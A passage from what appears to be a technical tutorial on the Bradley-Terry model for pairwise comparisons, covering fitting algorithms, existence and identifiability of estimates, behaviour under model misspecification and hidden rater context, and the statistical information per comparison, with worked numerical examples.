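4. Rescale the strengths so that their product is 1, which makes the utilities sum to zero.
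5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the strengths stop changing, then take logarithms to get the utilities.

The method can be slow. Fang and colleagues describe a 2023 alternative by Mark Newman, which replaces step 3 by

g_i = (sum over j of w_ij g_j/(g_i + g_j)) / (sum over j of w_ji/(g_i + g_j)).

On the example, updating the strengths all at once in Zermelo's method and one after another in Newman's gives these estimates:

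| Passes | Zermelo: B - A | Zermelo: C - A | Newman: B - A | Newman: C - A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.74 | 0.33 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 2.41 | 0.98 | 2.97 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.99 | 2.97 |

Newman's method gets within 0.01 of the answer after three passes, while Zermelo's takes about twenty. Fang and colleagues report that Newman's method is substantially faster in a variety of settings. They caution that it may diverge if it updates all strengths at once and nearly all the comparisons are between two groups of arms rather than within them.

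### When the estimate is infinite

A connected graph makes the utility differences identifiable, but a finite number of comparisons may still not give finite estimates. Suppose the learner has compared C only with B, and C has won all ten times. The log-likelihood of the ten results is -3.13 if C's utility is 1 above B's, -1.27 if it is 2 above, -0.07 if it is 5 above and -0.0005 if it is 10 above. It keeps rising toward zero as the difference grows, so no finite difference fits best, and the fitted probability that C beats B goes to 1. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 as a drawback of the model.

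L. R. Ford Jr. showed in 1957 that a finite estimate exists, and is unique once we fix the level, if and only if, for every division of the arms into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. An unbeaten arm violates this condition, and so does a group of arms that has won every comparison against the rest. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, restate the condition as a requirement that we can get from any arm to any other by following arrows drawn from winners to losers.

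*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the learner can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. Beforehand, the learner can only estimate how likely the condition is to hold. In our example, with ten comparisons per pair, the chance that no finite estimate exists is 19%, mainly because C may win all twenty of its comparisons. With twenty per pair, the chance falls to 3%.

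*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a stricter condition that is easier to analyze. The graph must be connected, and each arm in every compared pair must have won at least once against the other. If the learner compares each of these pairs at least L times, the probability that some pair has wins in only one direction is at most

K(K-1) (R/(1 + R))^L,

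where R is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. This goes to zero as L grows, but it greatly overstates the risk of an infinite estimate. For our three arms with L = 100, the bound is 4.7%, while the actual chance that Ford's condition fails is about one in 40 million.

If C has never lost a comparison, its estimated utility is infinite. The fit still ranks C first, and the comparisons between A and B still give an estimate of their difference. But the learner has no finite estimate of how far C is above A and B, so it cannot choose between B and a lottery that includes C. When one group has won every comparison against another, Wu and colleagues suggest analyzing the two groups separately.

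Statisticians often get a finite answer by adding a penalty or a Bayesian prior that favors moderate utilities. Fang and colleagues note that one family of priors has the same effect as adding fictitious comparisons to the data. If we add half a win for each side to C's ten wins over B, the estimated difference is log(10.5/0.5) = 3.0. Adding a tenth of a win for each side instead gives log(10.1/0.1) = 4.6, even though the ten real results are the same. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, make the general point that when the data do not bound the estimate in some direction, its size in that direction depends mainly on the strength of the penalty.

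Theorists have found conditions under which the estimates exist and their largest error shrinks to zero as the number of arms grows. Fang and colleagues review the case where the learner picks the pairs to compare at random. The learner needs to compare a share of pairs on the order of log(K)/K, the same order at which a random graph becomes connected. With 1,000 arms, ignoring constants, each arm would be compared with about seven others. Fang and colleagues list a unified theory for irregular comparison graphs as an open problem.

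### Fixing the level and the unit

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the utilities, so a fitting program has to set it. The program can make the utilities sum to zero, which turns 0, 1 and 3 into -1.33, -0.33 and 1.67. It can also set one reference arm to zero, which gives -3, -2 and 0 if the reference is C. The differences between arms are the same in both cases.

The choice does affect the program's reported standard errors. If B is the reference, the standard error for A is that of the difference between A and B, so a poorly measured reference makes every other arm look uncertain. Wu and colleagues found this in a survey at Carnegie Mellon University, where 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. A widely used statistics package took the first activity in the data, "Virtual Meeting", as the reference, although only eight comparisons included it. As a result,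 all the other activities had very wide confidence intervals. When they made the utilities sum to zero instead, the wide interval moved to "Virtual Meeting" and most of the others became narrow. They prove that this constraint gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint, and recommend it. The survey contains the same information about the difference between any two activities under either convention.

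To find the actual level, the learner needs outside information about at least one arm. Suppose it has pulled A often enough in an ordinary bandit problem to know that A's mean reward is 10. If s is 1, the utilities of A, B and C are 10, 11 and 13.

If s is unknown, the learner can recover it by knowing the utility of a second arm. Suppose the learner knows that A is worth 10 and B is worth 12. The log-odds of B over A are 1 and the utility difference is 2, so s must be 2. C is 3 above A in log-odds, so it is worth 10 + 2 × 3 = 16. If s is already known, the learner can use the second arm's utility to check the model instead.

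The two known arms should not be too close together, because any error in their measured log-odds becomes an error in the unit. With 100 comparisons between them, the standard error of s is about 23% of its value if the known arms are A and B, and about 16% if they are A and C.

Li and Xu describe a similar convention for a utility that depends on one numerical attribute, such as price. They assign utilities of 0 and 1 to the two ends of the attribute's range. This fixes the level and the unit, but the noise scale is then meaningful only relative to that range.

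### Utilities built from features

So far every arm has had its own unknown utility. If the learner can describe each arm by a list of d features x_i, it can assume that mu_i = theta·x_i, a weighted sum of the features. It then has d weights to estimate instead of K utilities, and it can predict the utilities of arms it has never compared. The log-odds become

log(p_ij / (1 - p_ij)) = theta·(x_i - x_j)/s,

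so fitting theta is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The original model is the special case where each arm has a feature of its own. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes it this way: each comparison is a list of zeros with a 1 for the first arm and a -1 for the second, and the utilities must sum to zero.

With shared features, the comparison graph no longer has to be connected. Li and Xu give an example with four arms whose features are (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0). The learner compares the first arm with the second and the third with the fourth, so the graph is in two pieces. Suppose s = 1 and the true weights are (2, 1). The log-odds of the second arm over the first are 3, the sum of the weights. The log-odds of the fourth over the third are 1, the first weight minus the second. These two equations determine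 both weights, so the four utilities are 0, 3, 1 and 2.

The level in this example comes from assuming that an arm with both features at zero has zero utility. The learner could allow for a different level by adding a constant feature, equal to 1 for every arm, but that feature cancels in every difference between arms, so the learner cannot identify its weight from comparisons.

More generally, comparisons reveal nothing about theta in a direction v if v·(x_i - x_j) = 0 for every compared pair. If the learner in the example compares only the first two arms, it learns that the weights add up to 3. The weights (2, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) all fit, so the learner cannot tell which of the third and fourth arms is better. Theta can be identified only if the feature differences of the compared pairs span all d dimensions, which takes at least d pairs.

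When the comparisons do not identify theta in every direction, Li and Xu make the estimate unique by setting its component in each unidentified direction to zero. This gives the weights (1.5, 1.5), which fit the observed comparison perfectly and predict a tie between the third and fourth arms. The convention produces that tie, but the fourth arm actually beats the third 73% of the time.

The same limit applies to the reward functions that developers fit to people's choices between a language model's responses. Fang and colleagues explain that people compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph splits into one piece per prompt, and a shared reward function connects the pieces. But a feature that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses and cancels out. In a linear model, the comparisons therefore do not determine its weight, and the difference in utility between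 responses to different prompts may be unidentified.

When the features may not fully explain the arms' utilities, a model can give each arm an additional utility. It then needs further constraints, because the additional utilities could otherwise account for the effects of the features. Li and Xu discuss one such model, in which the additional utilities must sum to zero and be uncorrelated with every feature.

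The weights also need a convention to fix their unit. Li and Xu usually set s to 1. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) instead assumes that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

Ge and colleagues also show that predicting preferences can be much easier than recovering the weights. When the judge makes no errors, a modest number of randomly drawn pairs is enough to predict most new comparisons from the same source. But the weights can remain unknown, because each answer gives only the sign of theta·(x_i - x_j), and many different weights may produce the same signs on the pairs drawn. A learner that can choose its own pairs can estimate the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

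Even if theta is identifiable, a finite record may not give a finite estimate of it. Li and Xu prove that a unique finite estimate exists with high probability once the number of comparisons exceeds a multiple of

B^3 × m × d^(3/2),

apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the odds in any compared pair, and m, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the comparisons cover the feature directions. The result covers any fixed set of pairs that identifies theta, and needs no penalty or preset limits on the weights. It is better as a guide to how the requirement grows than as a number to plan with. In the example of A, B and C, the odds reach 20, so B cubed alone is about 8,000, although sixty comparisons in all gave a finite estimate 97% of the time. For models that combine features with separate utilities for each arm, Fang and colleagues describe the methods for testing the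 weights and putting confidence intervals around them as largely undeveloped.

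## What do fitted utilities mean when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong?

Suppose arm X always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm Y gives 0.4 with probability 0.6 and 1.0 with probability 0.4. Y has the higher mean reward, at 0.64. But if the judge sees both rewards in each round and picks the larger, X wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data then puts X's utility above Y's by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. The fit reproduces the win probability exactly but reverses the order of the arms' mean rewards.

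### When the better arm wins less often

Y usually loses by 0.1 and sometimes wins by 0.5. The mean reward depends on the size of these margins, but each comparison counts as one result whatever its margin.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, a Bradley-Terry fit puts the arms in the order of their mean rewards if the noise around those means is independent and has the same distribution for every arm, even if that distribution isn't Gumbel. In the example, the noise differs between the arms because X's reward never varies and Y's is lopsided.

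The linear link of Ailon and colleagues avoids the problem even when the noise differs. Their judge also responds to the rewards of the round, but a wider margin makes a win more likely. When Y pays 0.4, it wins with probability (1 + 0.4 - 0.5)/2 = 0.45. When it pays 1.0, it wins with probability 0.75. Overall, Y wins with probability

0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.57,

which is also what the link gives for the two means, (1 + 0.64 - 0.5)/2, because only the average margin matters under a linear link.

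With a curved link, the result depends on how noisy the judge is. If the judge applies a logistic link with noise scale 1 to each round's rewards, Y wins 53% of the time. Y wins 56% at a noise scale of 0.1 but only 47% at 0.05. A judge who reliably detects small differences gives Y's frequent narrow losses almost as much weight as its large wins, so judging each round more accurately can produce a worse ranking of the arms.

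The fitted utilities also put the arms in the right order when rewards are always 0 or 1, because there is only one possible margin. Suppose X and Y give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.64. Y is strictly better in 32% of rounds, X in 18%, and the rest are ties. If the judge flips a coin to settle ties, Y wins 57% of the time, exactly as under the linear link. If the learner drops the ties, the remaining results follow the Bradley-Terry model with the strength of an arm equal to mu_i/(1 - mu_i), so the fitted utilities are the log-odds of the means instead of the means themselves.

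Comparing the rewards of the round can even produce a cycle. Add an arm Z that pays 0.6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 0.36:

| Comparison | Win probability | Mean rewards |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.64 |
| Y over Z | 0.64 | 0.64 and 0.36 |
| Z over X | 0.60 | 0.36 and 0.50 |

Arms X, Y and Z have a clear order by mean reward, but the comparisons between them do not. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) defines a duel as a report of which arm had the higher reward, and assumes that the win probabilities follow an order. This assumption rules out some reward distributions, including those of X, Y and Z. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) finds a related problem with sequences of actions, where there may be no unique best policy if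 the preferences between sequences are deterministic.

### When raters care by different amounts

A pool of raters can cause the same reversal. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data the model is fitted to. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although low-income students rely on this information to see how they can afford college.

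Suppose that reading about the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. The average benefit is 0.12. But if all users pick what they prefer, the grant information wins only 20% of comparisons, and its fitted Bradley-Terry utility is 1.39 below that of the alternative. This is like the example of X and Y, with a random choice of user in place of the random draw.

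No analysis of these comparisons can correct the error. Every answer would be the same if the grant information were worth only 0.2 to low-income students, but the average benefit would then be -0.04. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that any algorithm that estimates utilities from comparisons will, for some population, rank the arms differently from their average utilities, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Numerical ratings would avoid this problem if people reported their utilities on a common scale, because a least-squares fit to the ratings converges to the average.

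Noise in the raters' answers helps recover the right order, because people who care more then answer more consistently. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with s = 1, high-income users choose the grant information 47.5% of the time and low-income users choose it 73.1% of the time. It wins 52.6% of comparisons overall, so the order is right. But if all the stakes are ten times as large, it wins only 41.5% and the order reverses, because high-income users now reject it fairly reliably, while low-income users can at most choose it every time.

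A learner might try to separate the groups and then average their utilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, study two groups that each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, when the learner does not know which group gave each answer. With four arms, there are six win probabilities and seven unknowns (three utility differences per group, plus the share of each group), so the solution is not unique. With five arms, there are ten probabilities and nine unknowns. Zhang and colleagues prove that with five or more arms the win probabilities determine both sets of utility differences and the groups' shares, but not which group is which. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so utilities drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be among them.

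The result assumes exact win probabilities and leaves open how many comparisons the learner would need to tell the groups apart. The learner also recovers each group's utility differences only relative to that group's noise, so to average utilities across groups, it has to know the ratio of their noise scales or assume the scales are equal.

Hidden context can also be a difference in the instructions given to raters. In a dataset that Anthropic collected to train chatbots, raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted one reward model to each part and one to both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model fitted to the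 harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model fitted to both.

They also fitted a distribution of utilities to each response in the combined data, then scored each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution. In the better of two versions, the model preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the prompts. It predicted helpfulness judgments with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This is consistent with their impossibility result because the method adds the assumption that the utilities of the two responses in a pair are independent draws. A single rater's opinions of two responses may well be related.

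### What the fit converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the data, a list of winners and losers, and ask when a Bradley-Terry model can represent it. The general condition is the multiplication of odds along chains. They also give a condition on how the list came about. If the winner and the loser in each entry are independent draws, the winner from one distribution and the loser from another, then the model fits exactly, and the utility of an arm is

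log(probability of drawing it as a winner / probability of drawing it as a loser).

For example, suppose the loser is equally likely to be A, B or C, while the winner is A in 4.2% of draws, B in 11.4% and C in 84.4%. Among the entries that pair B with C, the odds that C is the winner are 0.844/0.114 = 7.4. A Bradley-Terry model with utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C gives the same odds, and it also matches the odds for the other two pairs. For any set of Bradley-Terry win probabilities, some list of this kind produces them, although real data that fit the model may have come about differently.

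Pukdee and colleagues point out that a developer can satisfy the condition by taking the preferred response from a "good" generator and the rejected one from a "bad" generator. The model then fits perfectly, but the utilities describe the generators, so a good fit doesn't prove that the utilities measure what responses are worth to a reader. For example, a response that the good generator produces twice as often as the bad one gets a utility of log 2 = 0.69, whatever its worth.

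When no Bradley-Terry model can represent the data, the fit converges to the closest one. To measure closeness for a single pair, let p be the true win probability and q the model's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

p log(p/q) + (1 - p) log((1 - p)/(1 - q)),

which is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood with unlimited data minimizes the average of this divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared. The proof groups the entries for each pair. Their average contribution to the negative log-likelihood is -p log q - (1 - p) log(1 - q), which equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on p. No choice of utilities changes that term, so minimizing the total means minimizing the weighted divergences.

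The weights don't matter if the model is true, because every divergence can then be zero at once. Otherwise they can matter a great deal. Suppose B beats A with probability 0.731 and C beats B with probability 0.881, as before, but C beats A with probability only 0.8. The fitted utilities depend on which comparisons the learner makes:

| Comparisons | B - A | C - B | C - A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A with B and B with C, equally often | 1 | 2 | 3 |
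| These two pairs, each ten times as often as A with C | 0.93 | 1.87 | 2.80 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.62 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| A with C, ten times as often as each other pair | 0.39 | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Only A with C | unknown | unknown | 1.39 |

The learner fits a gap between A and C of 3 from the chain and 1.39 from the direct comparison. Repeating a schedule makes its estimate more precise but doesn't move it toward the other values. The judge's preferences are the same in every row, and none of the fitted gaps is more correct than the others.

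The comparison schedule can change the learner's decisions. Take a lottery with a 30% chance of C and a 70% chance of A. With the first row's utilities, the lottery is worth 0.9 more than A and B is worth 1 more than A, so the learner should take B. With the fourth row's utilities, the lottery is worth 0.44 more than A and B is worth 0.39 more, so it should take the lottery. A bandit algorithm changes its schedule as it learns, since it compares promising arms more and more often, and this alone can make its fitted utilities drift.

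If the learner compares all pairs equally often, the fitted utilities rank the arms by their average probability of winning, called the Borda score after a similar voting rule. Against the same opponents, an arm with a higher fitted utility has more expected wins. The fit matches expected wins to actual wins, so that arm also has more actual wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this ranking result for data with hidden context.

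The Borda ranking can be wrong even if the arm with the higher mean wins every pairwise contest more than half the time. Consider three arms with normally distributed rewards:

| Arm | Mean | Standard deviation | Win probability against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 4 | 0.55 against V, 0.60 against W | 0.57 |
| V | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 against U, 0.96 against W | 0.71 |
| W | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 against U, 0.04 against V | 0.22 |

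U has the highest mean reward, but its rewards vary so much that it beats V and W only slightly more than half the time, while V beats W almost every time. If each pair is compared equally often, V's fitted utility is about 0.4 higher than U's. If the learner compares only U with V and U with W, U has the highest fitted utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues write both average utility and the Borda score as averages over raters. Average utility uses each rater's utility for the arm, while the Borda score uses the arm's percentile in that rater's ranking. A rater who loves an arm therefore has no more influence on its Borda score than one who narrowly prefers it to all the others. They note that this can be bad, as in the Pell Grant example, where strong preferences should get more weight, or good, because favoring whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

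They tested the result on artificial data where the options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 has utility a for every rater. From 0.8 upward, it has utility 2a for half of the raters and 0 for the other half, so its average is still a. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda score. For a = 0.9, that score is 0.5, because the option beats 90% of the others for half of the raters, while for the other half it ties with the few options from 0.8 upward and beats none. The option at 0.4 has the same score, although its average utility is less than half as large.

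### What weaker assumptions still define

A learner that doubts the Bradley-Terry model can assume less about the win probabilities. Then fewer of its questions have answers:

| Assumption | What the win probabilities define |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | Utility differences, in units of the noise scale |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | An order, which a fit with equal comparisons recovers |
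| Total order: the higher arm of each pair wins more than half the time | An order, which such a fit may get wrong |
| One arm beats every other arm | A best arm (the Condorcet winner) |
| None | Borda scores and a von Neumann winner |

Each assumption in the table implies the ones below it. The orders and winners depend on how often arms win comparisons, which does not always match their mean rewards. If X and Y are the only arms, X is the Condorcet winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues sort bandit algorithms by these assumptions, which also affect the regret an algorithm can guarantee.

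**Strong stochastic transitivity** means that if i ranks above j, then i does at least as well as j against every third arm. So i has the higher Borda score, which is why comparing all pairs equally often recovers the order. The example where C beats A with probability 0.8 violates the condition, because C does better against B than against A, the weakest arm. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a relaxed version that allows violations up to a factor gamma. If i ranks above j and j above k, then gamma times the margin of i over k must be at least as large as the margins of i over j and of j over k, where a margin is the win probability minus one half. In the example, the margins are 0.3 for C over A and 0.381 for C over B, so gamma must be at least 1.27. For U, V and W, it must be at least 4.6.

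Strong transitivity is a much weaker condition than the existence of a utility scale. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with four cars that run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter and also become less comfortable in that order. If one car gets at least 10 kilometers per liter more than the other, the buyer always picks it. Otherwise the buyer chooses by comfort, with some noise. The first car beats the second with probability 6/8, the third beats the fourth with probability 5/8, the first beats the third with probability 7/8, and the second always beats the fourth.

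These probabilities violate the quadruple condition, which holds in any model with utilities and a link. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so the condition requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it does so less often. No utilities therefore fit under any link, even though the order of the cars is clear. Shah and colleagues prove that some sets of win probabilities with strong transitivity stay far from every model with one utility per arm, however many arms there are. They also cite a 1997 study of people's choices by Ballinger and Wilcox, which "soundly rejected" the usual parametric curves but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

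The learner can still estimate the win probabilities accurately without assuming a link. Shah and colleagues show that if strong transitivity holds and the learner compares each pair of K arms once, the best possible average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, apart from logarithmic factors. That is nearly the rate for a known link such as the logistic. A single comparison gives little information about its pair, but the order lets the learner pool results from neighboring arms.

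The estimator that achieves this 1/K rate searches all possible orders of the arms for the best-fitting table, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no efficient algorithm can compute it. A faster method, which simplifies the table of results by removing its weaker patterns, has an error proportional to 1/sqrt(K). For a hundred arms, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, an ordinary maximum likelihood fit achieves 1/K and is easy to compute.

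If we assume only that the arms have a total order, the pooling no longer works, and the worst-case error in estimating the win probabilities is almost as large as with no assumption at all. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) replaces transitivity with the assumption that the table of win probabilities is approximately low-rank. This allows cycles while keeping the number of unknowns manageable.

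A **Condorcet winner** is an arm that beats every other arm. The other arms may form cycles, so there can be a best arm without a full ranking. There may also be no Condorcet winner, as with X, Y and Z. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) report in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that this happens regularly in practice. They observe that a population's preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's do. Suppose a third of raters rank C above B above A, a third rank B above A above C, and a third rank A above C above B. Then C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, each with probability 2/3. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the three arms equal utilities.

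The Borda score can be computed from any table of win probabilities, but it depends on which arms are in the table. For X, Y and Z, the scores are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48, so Y is first. If we add a copy of Y, X gets a second opponent that it usually beats, and its score rises to 0.53. Y's score falls to 0.51 because it beats its copy only half the time. X is now first, although the choice facing the learner has not changed. A Bradley-Terry fit with the same number of comparisons for each pair would change its ranking in the same way.

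A **von Neumann winner**, a lottery over arms that wins at least half the time against every arm, avoids this problem. Dudík and colleagues show that one always exists. They treat the comparison as a game in which two players each choose an arm and the player with the preferred arm wins. Since the game is symmetric, neither player can have an advantage, and the minimax theorem guarantees a random strategy that at least breaks even. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Adding copies of an arm does no harm, because the lottery can divide that arm's probability among them.

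For X, Y and Z, the von Neumann winner plays X with probability 0.41 and Y and Z with probability 0.29 each. No arm beats this mixture more than half the time, but its mean reward is only 0.50, compared with 0.64 for always playing Y. The mixture is a sensible goal for winning comparisons, but the comparisons alone are not enough to identify Y as the better choice for reward.

### Why keep the model anyway

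People use the Bradley-Terry model on data that clearly violate it, and it often predicts better than models with weaker assumptions. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from language models. They split each dataset at random, fitted ratings to one part, and checked whether adding these ratings improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other part. If the model were true, the added ratings would not help, because the second fit would already contain everything useful about the players. The test rejected the model on all eight datasets, although for Chatbot Arena they used different extra predictors.

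They then compared methods for predicting the next result. Elo, the rating system used in chess, is a running version of a Bradley-Terry fit. After each game, the winner's rating rises in proportion to how unexpected the win was, and the loser's falls by the same amount. The alternatives include a version with several numbers per player, which can represent cycles, and a method that uses only the past win rate of the exact pair. The table shows the average log loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.693:

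| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | Win rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Tang and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A richer model can come closer to the truth, but it has more to estimate. The tennis data contain fewer than 200,000 matches among about 7,000 players, who form more than 24 million pairs. Most pairs have never played each other, so a method that treats each pair separately has almost no data to use. In Hearthstone, with only 27 players and thousands of games for each, the richer models do better.

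In chess and Go, the version of Elo with several numbers per player slightly outperforms plain Elo. But TrueSkill, which gives each player one rating, tracks its uncertainty and uses a normal link, beats both. In those games, Elo's weakness seems to come more from how it updates ratings than from using a single scale. In Chatbot Arena, the violation of the model is statistically clear, yet the methods predict about equally well. With a dataset that large, it is possible to detect a departure from the model that is too small to matter for prediction.

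These results support using the model to predict comparisons. They are weaker evidence about utilities, because log loss measures only how accurate the predicted win probabilities are. In the example of X and Y, the fit predicts the comparisons as well as any method could, but its utilities are in the wrong order.

Tang and colleagues also found that methods that predict well tend to rank pairs of players well. But they warn that Elo can fail to give a consistent ranking when the matchmaking is arbitrary, even if the players have a true order. Suppose player 1 beats player 3 in 60% of games, player 3 beats player 4 in 60%, player 2 beats player 4 in 90%, and no other pairs meet. A Bradley-Terry fit puts player 2's utility 1.39 above player 1's. Yet player 1 could be the better player. Strong transitivity would hold if player 1 beat player 2 in 55% of games and player 4 in 95%, and player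 2 beat player 3 in 60%. If every pair then played equally often, player 1 would win the most games, so the fit would rank player 1 above player 2.

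## How many comparisons match the precision of rewards?

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is correct and s = 1. With enough comparisons, the learner can then estimate any utility difference to any precision, but the number it needs depends on the size of the difference. A reward learner needs the same number of pulls whether two arms are equal or 5 apart. For a standard error of 0.1, a comparison learner needs about 400 comparisons if the arms are equal and about 15,000 if they are 5 apart.

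### The information in one comparison

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity. The information from independent observations adds up, and no unbiased estimate can have a variance below one divided by the total. To calculate it for one observation, we take the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with the unknown quantity, square it, and average over the possible observations.

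Let arm i beat arm j with probability p. As the utility difference grows, the log-likelihood changes at a rate of 1 - p if i wins and -p if i loses. The average square is

p(1 - p)^2 + (1 - p)p^2 = p(1 - p).

With noise scale s, each comparison provides information p(1 - p)/s^2 about the utility difference. When s = 1, the standard error of the estimated difference after n comparisons is about 1/sqrt(n p(1 - p)).

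The learner may instead see the difference between two noisy rewards, not just which one is larger. If each reward has independent Gumbel noise of scale 1, the difference has logistic noise. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the utility gap is 2u - 1, where u is uniform between 0 and 1, and its average square is 1/3. This average is the same for every pair of arms, so 300 observed differences estimate any pair's gap with a standard error of 0.1.

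| Utility gap | Win probability | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Share of the information in the noisy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 400 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 510 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 950 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 2,200 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 15,000 | 2% |

When two arms have equal utility and the noise is logistic, the single bit from a comparison keeps three quarters of the information in the full difference between their rewards. With normal noise, it keeps 2/pi, or 64%. The share falls as the gap in utility grows. If the normal noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1.7, which makes Thurstone's model resemble the logistic one, the share is 19% at a gap of 3 and 2% at a gap of 5.

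When the noise is Gumbel, a learner that sees both rewards separately can do even better. Each reward carries information of 1 about its own arm, so 200 pairs of rewards are enough if the learner uses an estimator designed for Gumbel noise. Subtracting one sample mean from the other takes 329 pairs.

Large gaps take so many comparisons to estimate because the learner has to infer the size of the gap from upsets, the comparisons that the weaker arm wins. If C always beats A, the gap could be 5 or 50. The 2,200 comparisons in the table include about 105 upsets, and the 15,000 include about 101. Estimating any large gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 upsets, and each additional unit of utility in the gap makes upsets rarer by a factor of about 2.7.

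Finding the order of two arms takes fewer comparisons when the gap between them is large, whereas measuring the gap takes more. At a gap of 3, one comparison gives the right order with probability 0.95. Reaching the same reliability by majority vote takes 11 comparisons at a gap of 1 and about 1,100 at a gap of 0.1. After 400 comparisons at a gap of 0.1, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the gap itself, so it can still be unclear which arm is better.

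A more accurate judge can also make a gap harder to measure. Halving the noise scale to 0.5 makes rewards four times as informative, but A then beats C in only 0.25% of comparisons, so the learner needs about 10,100 comparisons instead of 2,200 to measure the gap between them. For two arms 3 apart, the most informative judge has a noise scale of about 1.25.

### Measuring a gap through other arms

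The learner can also estimate the gap between A and C by comparing both with B. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, treats the comparison graph as an electrical network to work out how much such indirect comparisons help. Each compared pair is a resistor, and its resistance is the variance of the estimate from that pair alone:

1 / (number of comparisons × p(1 - p)).

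Resistances add along a chain, and their inverses add across parallel routes between two arms. The resulting effective resistance between the arms is the lowest variance an unbiased estimate of the difference in their utilities can have.

Suppose the learner compares each pair of A, B and C 100 times. The direct link between A and C has a resistance of 0.221. The route through B has a resistance of 0.051 + 0.095 = 0.146, so it is more informative than the direct link, although it uses twice as many comparisons. Together they give

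1 / (1/0.221 + 1/0.146) = 0.088,

or a standard error of 0.30, compared with 0.47 from the direct comparisons alone.

If only the gap between A and C matters, however, the learner should use all 300 comparisons on that pair, which gives a standard error of 0.27. Comparing each of two arms with a third arm exactly halfway between them saves comparisons only if the gap between the two is more than about 3.3. At a gap of 3, this indirect method takes about 2,700 comparisons instead of 2,200. At a gap of 5, it takes 5,700 instead of 15,000.

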